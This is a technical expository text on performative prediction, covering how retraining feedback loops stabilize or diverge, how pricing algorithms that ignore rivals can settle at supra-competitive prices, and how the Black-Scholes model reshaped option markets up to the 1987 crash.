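Both the forecasters and these autobidders become chaotic because their steps are too large. Mahrous and Di Pietro name damped retraining as a way to stabilize markets that would otherwise be unstable. A firm that damps moves only a fraction k of the way from its old model to the newly fitted one. In the market where two firms forecast the demand z = 10 + c(w1 + w2), each firm's next forecast becomes

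(1 − k)w + kz

Suppose that both forecasts are e away from the stable point. Demand is then se away from it, where s is the feedback multiplier, and the next forecasts are (1 − k)e + kse away. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by

1 − k(1 − s)

With s = −1.2, the multiplier is 1 − 2.2k, and the market settles for any k below 0.91. If both firms move halfway (k = 0.5), their forecasts are 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.55, which is practically at the stable point after three rounds. With s = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2k, which exceeds one for every positive k, so damping slows the runaway but doesn't stop it.

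In the oscillating market, demand lands on the opposite side of the stable point from the old forecast, so a firm that moves its forecast only part of the way toward the new data can end up closer to the stable point. In the runaway market, demand lands on the same side as the old forecast but further out, so any move toward the data takes the forecast further from the stable point.

The firms in Piliouras and Yu's model also damp their updates. Near the stable point their multiplier is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), the formula above with s = −L and k = 4.2η. A learning rate of 0.05 therefore means moving 21% of the way each round. This is why their market can stay stable at a total influence of 8.5, when full retraining with s = −L would become unstable at 1.

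One firm can sometimes stabilize a market by itself. Suppose that c is −0.6 for both firms, the first moves halfway, and the second retrains fully. Measured from the stable point, the next forecasts are

w1 → 0.2w1 − 0.3w2  
w2 → −0.6w1 − 0.6w2

The system's dominant eigenvalue, which governs its long-run growth, is about −0.78, compared with −1.2 when neither firm damps. The second firm's forecasts run 0, 10, 1, 7.6, 2.26 and 6.38, and the swings die out. They would die out with any k below 0.8 at the first firm.

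This works only because the second firm's own loop has a multiplier of −0.6, which makes it stable when the first firm stops updating its model. If the first firm's effect were −0.1 and the second's −1.1, s would still be −1.2, but the first firm could not stabilize the market even by freezing its model. The second firm would still overshoot by more each round, so it would have to damp its own updates.

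The firm that damps also forecasts better than its rival. In the example with equal effects, the first firm's errors after the opening round are 4, 4.6 and 3.04 in size, and the second's are 9, 6.6 and 5.34. A firm in an oscillating market therefore has a selfish reason to damp, even without an agreement with its competitors.

Even without a runaway of this simple kind, smaller steps do not always stabilize a market. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues also study autobidders that adjust continuously, which is the limit of ever smaller steps. They prove that, with suitable items and reserve prices, such bidders can approximate a broad class of other systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behavior. In their simulation of the resulting auction, nearby paths separated exponentially, at an estimated rate of 0.14 per unit of time. This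 shows that slow adjustment can fail, but because the auction is an elaborate construction, it does not indicate how often that would happen.

### Anchoring the model to a fixed reference

The penalty for leaving a fixed reference model, which steadied the oscillating market in the last section, can also stop a runaway. With a penalty of strength λ and a reference forecast r, each firm's next forecast is

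(z + λr) / (1 + λ)

Each round now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by s/(1 + λ). With s = 1.2, the forecasts converge for any λ above 0.2. At λ = 0.5 and r = 0, they climb and level off at 33.3.

They stop away from the original stable point of −50. Demand is 50 when both firms forecast 33.3, so both forecasts are too low by 16.7 every week, and the penalty keeps the firms from correcting them. Only a reference of −50 would leave the equilibrium at −50, and the firms could choose that reference only if they already knew where the equilibrium was.

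Damping is also a penalty, but it applies to changes from the previous model. A firm that minimizes its squared error plus λ times the squared distance from its last forecast moves a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the new data. At a stable point, the last and next forecasts are the same, so the penalty is zero and the stable point doesn't move. Damping cannot stop a runaway, because the penalty is measured from the last forecast, which moves with each retraining.

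| What the firms do | s = −1.2 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain fully | Growing swings (−1.2) | Runaway (1.2) |
| Both move halfway | Settle at 4.55 (−0.1) | Slower runaway (1.1) |
| One moves halfway | Settle at 4.55 (−0.78) | Slower runaway (1.14) |
| Both use the penalty λ = 0.5, r = 0 | Settle at 3.70 (−0.8) | Settle at 33.3 (0.8) |

The numbers in brackets are the factors by which the distance from equilibrium eventually changes each round. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may also remove the equilibria that originally made sense.

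### Searching for a stable point

Firms that cannot reach a stable point by retraining might try to find it another way. This is easy in the two-firm market, where the stable point solves a linear equation, but it can be very hard with many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is among the hardest problems in the class.

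The result concerns a single firm, but a market with several firms is at least as hard because it includes the single firm as a special case. The problem is already hard when ρ, the single-firm version of the convergence test, is only slightly above one. It remains hard with squared-error loss and a linear response, as long as the parameters must stay within fixed limits.

The core of the argument resembles damping. It starts from any hard problem of finding a point x with T(x) = x, for some known function T, and constructs a market where deploying the model x produces data with the average (1 − k)x + kT(x). A firm with squared-error loss retrains to that average, so its stable points are the solutions of the hard problem for any positive k. A small k brings ρ close to one without changing the solutions, but the firm must then find the stable point more precisely. This is why the hardness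 result ties the size of ρ to the accuracy required.

When the response can be any smooth function, a method that learns only by deploying models and observing the result of retraining may need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Stability as an average over time

Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The firm draws one model from the mixture at random each time it makes a prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

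Many common learning methods generate such mixtures. A learner's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss of the best single fixed model on the same data. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such a learner has deployed is stable to within its regret per round. The proof is short because low regret and stability have almost the same definition. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that the deployed models produced. The two differ only by sampling noise, which averages out.

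The theorem holds however strongly the data respond to the deployed model, and the response can be discontinuous. It also extends to any number of firms, however strongly they influence the data. If each firm runs a no-regret method on its own losses, the record of which models they deployed together is a stable mixture. Narang and colleagues' condition, by contrast, becomes harder to meet with each added firm.

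Refitting to the whole history of data, instead of only the latest round, is a no-regret method for strongly convex losses. In the surge-fare market, a company that does this and starts from 0 forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, gradually settling at one half. Each new week counts for less as the history grows, so the company in effect damps its updates more and more. But Fridays alternate between busy and quiet forever, because every second forecast is slightly above the cutoff.

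In other markets the deployed models themselves keep cycling. Regret compares a firm's whole record with a fixed alternative, so a firm whose models move in a circle can have low regret if every fixed model would have done worse. Suppose that two firms' demands, measured from their normal levels, are

z1 = w1 + 0.5w2  
z2 = w2 − 0.5w1

In round t each firm moves its forecast a fraction 1/√t of the way toward its latest data, which is a no-regret schedule when forecasts have upper and lower limits. When the second firm's forecast is high, the first firm's rises. That pulls the second firm's forecast down, which in turn lowers the first firm's. The forecasts circle around the normal level, completing their first three circuits near rounds 50, 180 and 390. Later circuits take longer because the steps shrink, but the swings do not die out. Neither firm has any reason to regret moving its forecast,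 because over a full circuit the best fixed forecast would have more than twice the typical error of the moving one.

The guarantee does rule out some cycles. A company that alternates between 0 and 1 in the surge-fare market has high regret, because a constant forecast of one half would have done far better. The regret of Piliouras and Yu's chaotic firms also keeps growing, because a weight fixed at 0.7 would have had a lower average error on the data they produced. The theorem does not apply to them because their learning rate never shrinks.

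A runaway can also end at a point that meets the definition of stable. If two firms with s = 1.2 refit to their whole history and never forecast more than 100, their forecasts reach 100 in about 160 rounds, compared with seven under ordinary retraining. Demand is then 130, so both forecasts are 30 too low every week. The firms are still at a stable point, because no forecast of 100 or less fits the data better.

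Firms get the mixture's stability only if they deploy the mixture itself, which would be difficult for competitors. The theorem for several firms covers the combinations of models that were in use at the same time. To reproduce the data, the firms would have to draw the same past week at random and all return to their models from that week. If each drew a week independently, they would create combinations that had never occurred, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

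For a single firm, the remaining obstacle is the number of models it must try. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs roughly d log(1/ε) deployments for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of ε. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/ε. The paper also shows that when ρ is at most one, the firm can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. In the surge-fare market, averaging would give a forecast near one half, but no single forecast is stable in that market.

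## Models that leave out rivals, and customers who choose between models

The companies in the small pricing market treated last week's demand as fixed when they set a price. Many real pricing systems instead estimate how demand changes with price. They fit a line to the firm's own past prices and sales, then charge the price that would earn the most according to that line. The line often has no term for rivals' prices, because the firm cannot see them or prefers a simpler model. The firm's estimate of its customers' price sensitivity then includes the effect of rivals' price changes.

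### How a missing price biases the estimate

Suppose two sellers charge p1 and p2 and have no costs. Their weekly sales are

q1 = 120 − 10p1 + 5p2  
q2 = 120 − 10p2 + 5p1

A seller that raises its price by 1 loses 10 sales if its rival's price doesn't change. At the Nash equilibrium, which economists also call the competitive outcome, both sellers charge 8 and each earns 640. A single owner of both sellers would charge 12 and earn 720 from each.

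Suppose both sellers have been charging about 12, and both try 11 in some weeks and 13 in others, always matching each other. Each sells 65 at a price of 11 and 55 at a price of 13. If each fits a line to its own prices and sales, it gets q = 120 − 5p. The line passes through every data point, and revenue along it is highest at a price of 12, so neither seller sees a reason to change. But its slope is half the true one, because whenever a seller raised its price, its rival did too, which sent some customers back. If one seller cut its price to 9 while the other stayed at 12, it would earn 810 instead of 720.

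If the sellers had picked their test weeks independently, each would have sold 70 on average at 11 and 50 at 13. The fitted slope would be −10, which is correct, and the best price on the line would be 9. Both would cut their prices, and further rounds of independent tests would take them to 8. This line would fit worse than the misleading one, because the rival's price would move sales by 5 in either direction and the seller could only treat that as noise.

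The bias depends on r, the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when the seller's own price rises by 1. The fitted slope is −10 + 5r. If r is the same for both sellers, the price at which neither wants to move is

120 / (15 − 5r)

This gives 8 when the sellers' prices are unrelated, 9.6 when r is 0.5, and 12 when the prices move in step. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2018), in *Bandits and Collusion*, use unrelated and matched prices as their two benchmarks. If one seller always raises its price when the other cuts, r is −1, and each seller instead overestimates its customers' price sensitivity. Both then settle at a price of 6 and earn 540.

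### Which price the sellers reach

In 1975, the economist Alan Kirman studied a market with two firms, neither of which knew that the other affected its demand. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, analyzed two sellers who repeatedly estimate demand from their own prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can converge to the Nash equilibrium, to the cooperative price, or to one of many other limits that depend on the starting conditions. Sellers can earn more at some of these limits than at the Nash equilibrium.

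The example shows why starting conditions can matter forever. Suppose the sellers' early prices averaged 10 and r was 0.6. The best price on each fitted line is then 10, so both sellers charge 10 from then on. Because a sale at the average price provides no information about the slope, the early correlation keeps affecting the estimate. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) explain in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that Cooper and colleagues found their limits by constructing a three-period history of this kind for each target price. This shows which prices can persist, but not which ones sellers would reach from an ordinary start.

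*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studied firms that set prices with bandit algorithms, which try out several prices and gradually favor the ones that have earned most. It found that when random variation in demand hides the effect of a price change, long-run prices are consistent with the Nash equilibrium. When the price tests are more informative, prices end up higher and can reach the joint-monopoly level. A firm that cannot see its rival's price cannot distinguish the effect of that price on demand from random error, and if there is little random error, two firms with the same algorithm learn the same things at the same time. With no noise, according to Baek and colleagues, the firms' prices move together from the third round.

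Baek and colleagues show that sellers' prices can come to move together without identical algorithms or coordinated tests. Their sellers first test random prices, chosen independently, and then stop testing and follow their fitted lines. Suppose the two sellers above start by testing prices around 10. Their tests are unrelated, so their slopes are right at first, and both start cutting toward the competitive price. As both prices fall together, r becomes positive and the fitted lines flatten. If the original tests were small, a slight joint fall brings r to 0.6, and the sellers stop close to 10.

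Starting with low prices can be worse for customers. If both sellers initially test prices around 7, they start raising their prices. The joint climb comes to dominate their data, r approaches 1, and prices rise past 8 to 12. Baek and colleagues prove this pattern for sellers with the same starting average, in the limit of very small tests and a very long run. Prices stay at the starting average if it is between the competitive and monopoly prices, and otherwise move to the monopoly price (or the highest price allowed, if that is lower).

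With realistic amounts of noise, the outcome depends partly on chance. In 2,500 simulated runs of this market, both sellers started with test prices averaging 7.92 (converted to the units used here), just below the competitive price. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price, and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. Larger initial tests move prices toward the competitive level because they give each seller more price variation independent of its rival.

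Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 Boston rental homes, treating each as a separate firm. Median rents ended above the competitive level from most starting points, and most of the rise came within the first 50 rounds. A single owner of all the homes would have charged about 25% more than the competitive rents. The simulation can't show whether actual Boston rents are too high, because it uses the observed rents as the competitive benchmark.

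Some markets of this kind never settle. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) describes a duopoly in which both firms keep changing the weight they give to several demand models. The market repeatedly goes through periods of collusive prices, even though the design rules out every channel for collusion.

### Sellers who keep testing

The sellers in Baek and colleagues' study stop experimenting. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) reach a much less worrying conclusion about sellers who never stop. Each seller adds a small random change to the price it calculates from its demand model. Wu and Zeevi call a seller oblivious if its model omits rivals' prices and informed if its model includes them.

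If all sellers are oblivious and their tests fade over time, average prices converge to limits that depend on each market's history. For two sellers, the conditions for a resting point are two equations in four unknowns: the two prices and each seller's value of r. In simulations, most markets ended above the competitive level when both sellers' tests faded at the same rate, but prices clustered near that level when the rates differed.

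The difference arises because r is the covariance between the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. If one seller's price varies ten times as widely as its rival's, its r is at most 0.1 in size, and in the example its slope estimate is off by at most 0.5 out of 10. That seller ends up close to its best response, while its rival's estimate can still be far off. Each seller therefore has a reason to vary its test prices more widely than the other does. Wu and Zeevi argue that this leads oblivious sellers to run tests that never fade.

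Such tests bring prices to the competitive level, but they cost money. In the example, a seller that randomly charges 1 more or 1 less than its best price loses 10 a week, or 1.6% of its competitive revenue. Informed sellers can avoid this lasting cost by gradually reducing their tests.

| Sellers | Price tests | Where prices settle | Long-run revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All oblivious | Fade | Depends on history | Above or below Nash |
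| All oblivious | Never fade | Around the Nash price | Below Nash |
| Mixed | Only the oblivious sellers' never fade | Around the Nash price | Nash for informed, below for oblivious |
| All informed | Fade | Nash price | Nash |

The convergence results in the last three rows hold under conditions that limit, among other things, how strongly sellers affect one another. The condition for the all-oblivious market seems far stricter than necessary. Wu and Zeevi simulated 18 markets that violated it by a factor of 10 to 100, and all still converged.

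Wu and Zeevi conclude that including rivals' prices is the better choice whatever the other sellers do. They regard high prices among oblivious sellers as a failure to learn rather than as collusion. Their conclusion depends on the escalation in testing. They argue that sellers have an incentive to escalate, but they don't prove that real sellers would. Two oblivious sellers stuck at 12 earn 720 each, while two informed sellers earn 640 each. The high price is fragile because a seller who discovered the true slope could earn 810 by cutting to 9, at least until its rival responded.

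### How the design of price tests fixes the outcome

Sellers' price tests may be correlated if the sellers use the same repricing software, face the same marketplace limits on how often they can update prices, or run discounts on the same holiday. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) shows that this correlation can determine where prices settle.

Their sellers work in batches. In each batch, a seller varies its price slightly around a central value. It then fits a linear demand model to that batch alone and moves its central price part or all of the way to the model's best price. Over time the batches get longer and the price changes get smaller. Since each seller discards its old data, an accidental correlation from the first few weeks cannot persist as it does for Baek and colleagues' sellers.

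If sellers see only their own prices, the correlation between their test prices serves as r. Suppose each seller alternates between a high and a low test price, and its rival charges its high price in 75% of the weeks when the seller's price is high and in 25% of the weeks when the seller's is low. The difference, 0.5, is r, and prices in the example converge to 9.6 from any starting point.

Economists call this a conjectural variations equilibrium. Each seller charges the price that would be best if its rival's price moved by r whenever its own moved by 1. The concept dates from the 1920s, and critics have long asked why firms would believe that rivals respond this way. Light and Wang's sellers don't believe it, but their biased estimates lead them to set prices as if they did. If every seller includes all rivals' prices in its model, the bias disappears and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium,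 even when the sellers' tests are correlated. The correlation can't be perfect, though, because a regression then couldn't separate the effect of one seller's price from another's.

Seeing only some rivals can push prices below the competitive level. In one of Light and Wang's examples, three small sellers watch a large one but not each other, and every pair of sellers has positively correlated tests. Once a small seller's model accounts for the large seller's price, the remaining price movements of the other small sellers tend slightly in the opposite direction to that seller's own, giving an r of −1/8.

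More information can also cost a seller money. Light and Wang consider a market where the first seller's demand is 100 − 10p1 + 9p2, the second seller's mirrors it, and only the second can see its rival's price. With r at 0.4, the first seller earns 882. If it also observes its rival's price, both sellers reach the Nash equilibrium and the first earns 826. This is consistent with Wu and Zeevi's advice because their sellers run independent tests, so an oblivious seller gets no lasting benefit from correlation. When Light and Wang change the 9 to a 4 and r to 0.5, observing the rival's price raises the first seller's revenue slightly, from 389.4 to 390.6.

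Light and Wang's convergence theorem requires own-price effects to outweigh the effects of rivals' prices. For linear demand with no negative correlations, each seller must satisfy

Σ (1 + 3r_ij) b_ij < 2b_ii

Here b_ii is the number of sales seller i loses when it raises its price by 1, b_ij is the number it gains when rival j does, and r_ij is the value of r for that pair, which is zero if seller i observes rival j's price. If the tests are independent, the own-price effect only has to exceed half the sum of the rivals' effects. Correlation makes the condition harder to meet. In the two-seller example, the condition becomes 5(1 + 3r) < 20, so r must be below 1.

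At r = 1, if the sellers' central prices are 11 and 13 and both move all the way to their new best prices, they swap prices in every batch, and the gap between them neither shrinks nor grows. If they move only part of the way, both converge to 12, so damping helps here as it did in the oscillating market of forecasters. With a cross-price effect of 9 instead of 5, full moves multiply the gap by 0.45 in each batch when tests are independent, but by 1.23 when r is 0.5. Correlated tests can therefore destabilize a market that would otherwise settle.

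When demand is not linear, its curvature also affects convergence. For the logit model, a standard model of how customers choose among products, Light and Wang show that independent tests lead to convergence if all products have the same price sensitivity and every seller's market share stays below 60%. If the stability condition fails, prices may cycle, but r still determines the direction in which each seller adjusts.

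### When customers choose the model

A firm's data also depend on who its customers are. If people choose the firm whose model works best for them, each firm trains its model mostly on data from people it already suits, and retraining then makes the model suit them better.

Suppose two ride-hailing apps each use a single number to estimate how long riders take to reach the pickup point. Three equally large groups of riders take 0, 4 and 10 minutes. Riders choose the app with the closer estimate, and each app refits to the average of its own riders. The apps might settle at estimates of 2 and 10, with the two faster groups sharing an app, or at 0 and 7, with the two slower groups sharing one. Both outcomes are stable, since no rider wants to switch and refitting changes nothing. But the average squared error across all riders is 2.67 in the first outcome and 6 in the second.

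Even in the worse outcome, the apps' own data give them no reason to change, as is true at any stable point. In that outcome, the app with an estimate of 0 makes no errors on its riders.

The initial split of the 4-minute riders decides the outcome. If exactly 20% of them use the first app and the rest use the second, the estimates are 0.67 and 7.33, equally far from 4. If a few more used the first app, its estimate would move closer to 4 and attract others, until it had the whole group. With slightly fewer, the whole group would end up at the second app. This positive feedback doesn't make the estimates diverge, because both switching and refitting reduce the riders' total error, which cannot fall forever.

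Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Specialization from Participation Dynamics and Multi-Learner Retraining*, prove a general version. When customers move toward services that work better for them and services update to fit their current customers, every stable outcome assigns each group of customers to a single service. Under mild assumptions, the outcome with the lowest total error is stable, but it need not be the only stable one, as the ride-hailing example shows. Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, therefore give a method for choosing the first users to learn from. It keeps the total error within a known factor of the lowest achievable, and that factor grows only logarithmically with the number of services.

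Even in the better outcome, specialization hurts riders who choose the wrong app. A single app serving all three groups would have an estimate of 4.67 and an average squared error of 16.9. With two apps at 2 and 10, riders do far better if they know which app suits them. But the app with an estimate of 10 would have an average squared error of 45.3 over all riders, so it would probably serve a newcomer who picked it at random badly. *Competing AI* (Ginart et al., 2020) found, in theory and in experiments on real datasets, that competition made predictors better for particular groups and worse for the population as a whole. It also found that having too few or too many competitors could lower quality for users. With few firms, some groups have no model that suits them, and with many, each firm has little data to learn from.

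Better models do not always help customers either. In *Competition over Data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022), competing firms can buy additional training data. Their models improved but also became more alike, and the accuracy that users experienced could fall. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy for users could also fall when firms get better data representations, meaning more informative descriptions of each user.

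For example, suppose three firms predict yes or no for users who look identical to them, and 60% of the users are a yes. Each user chooses a firm that predicts correctly for them, picking at random if firms tie. If all three firms predict yes, each gets a third of the market, but a firm that switched to no would get the 40% of users who are a no. At the Nash equilibrium, two firms predict yes and one predicts no, so every user can find a correct prediction. Now suppose better data let the firms divide users into groups in which 70% share the same answer. A firm that predicts the minority answer in a group would win only 30% of that group's users, less than the third it gets by matching the other firms, so all three predict the majority answer. The firms that already predicted the majority answer become more accurate, going from 60% to 70%, but the share of users who can find a correct prediction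 falls from 100% to 70%.

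## How option theory changed option prices

In the theoretical markets discussed so far, an assumed equation determined how data or prices responded to models. Sociologists have studied what people did with one real model and what happened to prices afterwards. Much of this work starts from Callon's claim that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions" (quoted in MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, 2006). Callon's "economics" includes any activity, academic or not, aimed at understanding or equipping markets. The claim is easy to accept in this broad sense, but it is much harder to show that traders' use of a theory made prices fit that theory better.

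MacKenzie and Millo made that argument in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened on April 26, 1973. They concluded that option theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage (profiting from price discrepancies at little or no risk), not because it revealed existing price patterns.

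MacKenzie's book extends the history, drawing on more than 60 interviews with finance theorists and market participants, the papers of the economist Fischer Black, the trade press, and economists' statistical tests of option prices. Interviewees can misremember events or prefer a flattering version, so MacKenzie checked their accounts against each other and, where possible, against published records and price data.

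### A price that needs no forecast

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike price, on or before a set date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value in 1973, with important contributions from Robert C. Merton. The formula is based on a trader's ability to copy an option by trading the share itself.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month. A call option with a strike price of $100 will then pay either $10 or nothing. A trader could get the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5, and buying half a share. After repaying the loan (at zero interest, for simplicity), the trader would have $10 or nothing. This copy of the option costs $5, so the option should cost $5 too. If the option sold for $7, a trader could sell it, buy the copy, and keep $2 whatever the share did.

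This calculation uses the size of the share's possible movement but not the probability that it will rise. If the share could go to $120 or $80, the option would be worth $10. In the full model, the share price moves continuously and at random, very large moves are extremely rare, and the trader keeps adjusting the number of shares in the copy. That number, one half in the example, is the option's delta. The trader has to estimate only one input, volatility, which is how much the share price will fluctuate.

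The model assumes that trading costs nothing, that traders can borrow freely at the riskless interest rate, that they can sell borrowed shares without penalty, and that their trades do not move prices. MacKenzie (2003) explains in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that these assumptions were far from true in 1973. Commissions were high, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and brokers who lent shares kept some or all of the interest on the proceeds from their sale.

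### From the formula to the trading floor

Options traders in Chicago made deals by shouting and signaling with their hands, and most found even a programmable calculator too slow, so they used paper. Black sold computer-generated sheets of theoretical prices and deltas. In 1975 a subscription covering 100 stocks cost $300 a month. Traders carried the sheets rolled up tightly, with only the rows they needed showing.

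Mathew Gladstein, who worked at a securities firm, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the exchange's first day. He found call options trading 30–40% above those prices and phoned Scholes to tell him the model was a joke. Scholes checked with Merton and replied that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

Sales like these push prices down, including for sellers who reject the model. Gary Gastineau, who wrote a widely used guide to options, thought the model's values were too low. But a seller who agreed with him still had to match the prices of competitors who trusted the model, or lose business.

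Many traders used the model for "spreading", which meant buying one option and selling another on the same share. Suppose again that a share costs $100, and that two call options on it expire on the same day. One has a strike price of $100 and sells for $7, and the other has a strike price of $105 and sells for $3.50. In the simple two-outcome version of the model, these prices are inconsistent, because the first is correct only if the share will move by $14 in either direction, and the second only if it will move by $12.

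A trader could sell eight of the first option for $56 and buy 13 of the second for $45.50. If the share then moved by $13 either way, the payoffs would cancel and the trader would keep the $10.50 difference. As more traders did the same, the first option would get cheaper and the second more expensive, until both prices implied the same movement. Traders express that movement as an implied volatility, which they find by solving the model for the volatility that matches an option's price.

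The model also affected the exchange's rules and reputation. Market makers (professional dealers) won an exemption from Regulation T. They could pay for their hedges, the shares they held to offset the risk of their options, entirely with borrowed money, as long as the number of shares stayed close to the model's delta. The exemption thus gave the model's users the unlimited credit that the model assumed they had. Burton Rissman, formerly the exchange's lawyer, credited the model with ending regulators' suspicion that options were a form of gambling.

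Firms that guaranteed traders' debts could also use the model to add up a trader's deltas and see how much the trader stood to lose if a share's price moved. MacKenzie doubts that these firms enforced limits strictly in the 1970s and 1980s, since a trader who disliked close supervision could switch to another firm.

### How closely prices came to fit

Black and Scholes tested their formula on a New York broker's records from 1966 to 1969 and found that it fit only approximately. Sellers generally got higher prices than the formula implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices on the Chicago exchange deviated from the formula even more.

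The fit had improved greatly by the second half of the decade. Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had also traded options, ran the most thorough test. He used the exchange's records from August 1976 to August 1978 and compared pairs of options that differed only in their strike price. For each pair, he found the volatility that brought the model closest to both prices, then measured the remaining gap. The gap was typically about 2%, though some were much larger. MacKenzie (2009), in *Is Economics Performative?*, reports that the gap was about 1% for stock index options, which began trading in 1983.

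The 30–40% gap on opening day and the later 2% measure different things. Gladstein compared market prices with values based on a separate estimate of volatility, whereas Rubinstein inferred the volatility from each pair of prices. If both options in the spreading example implied a movement of $14, they would pass Rubinstein's test perfectly, even if the share moved by only $10 and the first option was therefore overpriced by 40%. The 1970s tests are better evidence that option prices became consistent with each other than that their overall level became correct.

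Spreaders also traded on relative prices. Rubinstein tested whether options that differed only in strike price had the same implied volatility, and spreaders made money by finding pairs that did not. MacKenzie argues that this trading probably reduced the deviations Rubinstein was measuring. He calls the evidence circumstantial because it rests on how closely the trades matched the test.

Rubinstein also had to make judgments about the price data. In one of his examples, the same option on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. He therefore used weighted averages, and he excluded the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day because he thought prices at those times were artificial.

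The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 19, 1987. Under the model, a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. When Rubinstein repeated his test on prices from after the crash, the line was no longer flat. This uneven pattern, known as the volatility skew, was still there when MacKenzie wrote almost two decades later.

### Four grades of performativity

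MacKenzie distinguishes several ways in which using a theory can matter. The two strongest are special cases of effective performativity, which is a special case of generic performativity.

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence needed | Example from options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the market use the theory | Records or observation of its use | Black's sheets on the trading floor |
| Effective | Using it changes what happens | A comparison with the same activity without the theory | Trading firms coordinated by implied volatility |
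| "Barnesian" | Using it makes the market more like the theory | A closer fit after adoption, and reasons to think that use caused it | The shrinking price gaps of the 1970s |
| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the market less like the theory | A worse fit, and reasons to think that use caused it | Possibly the 1987 crash |

The evidence is strongest for effective performativity. The Chicago trading firm O'Connor and Associates had traders at several exchanges who reported implied volatilities to headquarters. If options on one oil company implied a volatility of 15% and options on a similar company 13%, managers could tell their traders to buy options on the second. Calculating an implied volatility requires an option-pricing model, so O'Connor could not have coordinated its traders this way without one.

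"Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that people make true by acting on them. Paper money, for example, is money because people treat it as money. Another example, from MacKenzie, is the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of how share prices reflect risk. It implied that all investors would hold the same mix of risky assets. That was plainly false, but the theory's supporters made it somewhat less so by helping to popularize index funds, which hold the shares in a broad market index.

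The Chicago market before the crash resembled a performatively stable point in the mathematical theory. When traders refitted the model to current prices by recalculating implied volatilities, they found nearly the same volatility at every strike price, which gave them little reason to abandon the model. The resemblance is loose because the traders updated only the volatility, not the formula.

Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that the standard for showing performativity may be too low. People create markets by acting in them, so in a trivial sense they always "perform" the economy. This objection applies most strongly to the generic grade. In *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the word itself, because J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances such as "I apologize", and traders do not change prices merely by stating a formula. MacKenzie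 and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, accept this point and describe their subject as cause and effect.

### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

The main candidate for counterperformativity is portfolio insurance, which pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. They traded shares or index futures to copy a put option, which gives the right to sell at a set price, instead of buying one. A trader can copy a call in the same way.

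Suppose a fund wants to guarantee that 1,000 shares, now priced at $100, will be worth at least $90 each in a year. With volatility of 20% a year and no interest, the Black-Scholes-Merton model implies that the fund should hold 735 shares and about $30,100 in cash. If the price soon falls to $90, the fund should sell shares until it has 540 left, and if it falls to $80, until it has 312. If the price rises again, the fund buys shares back.

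The method works only if the fund can sell gradually as the price falls. If the price dropped straight to $80 before the fund sold anything, its shares and cash would be worth $88,900, less than the $90,000 it wanted to guarantee. The method also requires that the fund's own sales do not lower the price. That is nearly true for a small fund selling alone, but not when many funds follow the same rule and sell together.

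Suppose bad news alone would lower share prices by 5%, and every 1% fall leads insured funds to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5%. The 5% fall then causes a further fall of 2.5%, which causes one of 1.25%, and so on, for a total of 10%. If ten equal funds did this selling, one fund alone would increase the total fall from 5% to only 5.3%. If the ten funds' combined response to each 1% fall were 0.8% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 25%. At 1% or more, prices would keep falling until the funds had nothing left to sell or enough buyers appeared.

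Funds that sell because prices have fallen make each fall more likely to lead to another. This is positive feedback, but it makes the model less accurate. The model assumes a random walk, in which one price change has no effect on the next and very large falls almost never happen.

On October 19, the S&P 500 index fell by about 20%, and futures on the index fell by 29%. A fund like the one in the example would have had to sell more than half its shares after a 20% fall. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that under the model's assumptions, the fall in futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. At a volatility of 20% a year, that fall was about 27 times a typical daily movement.

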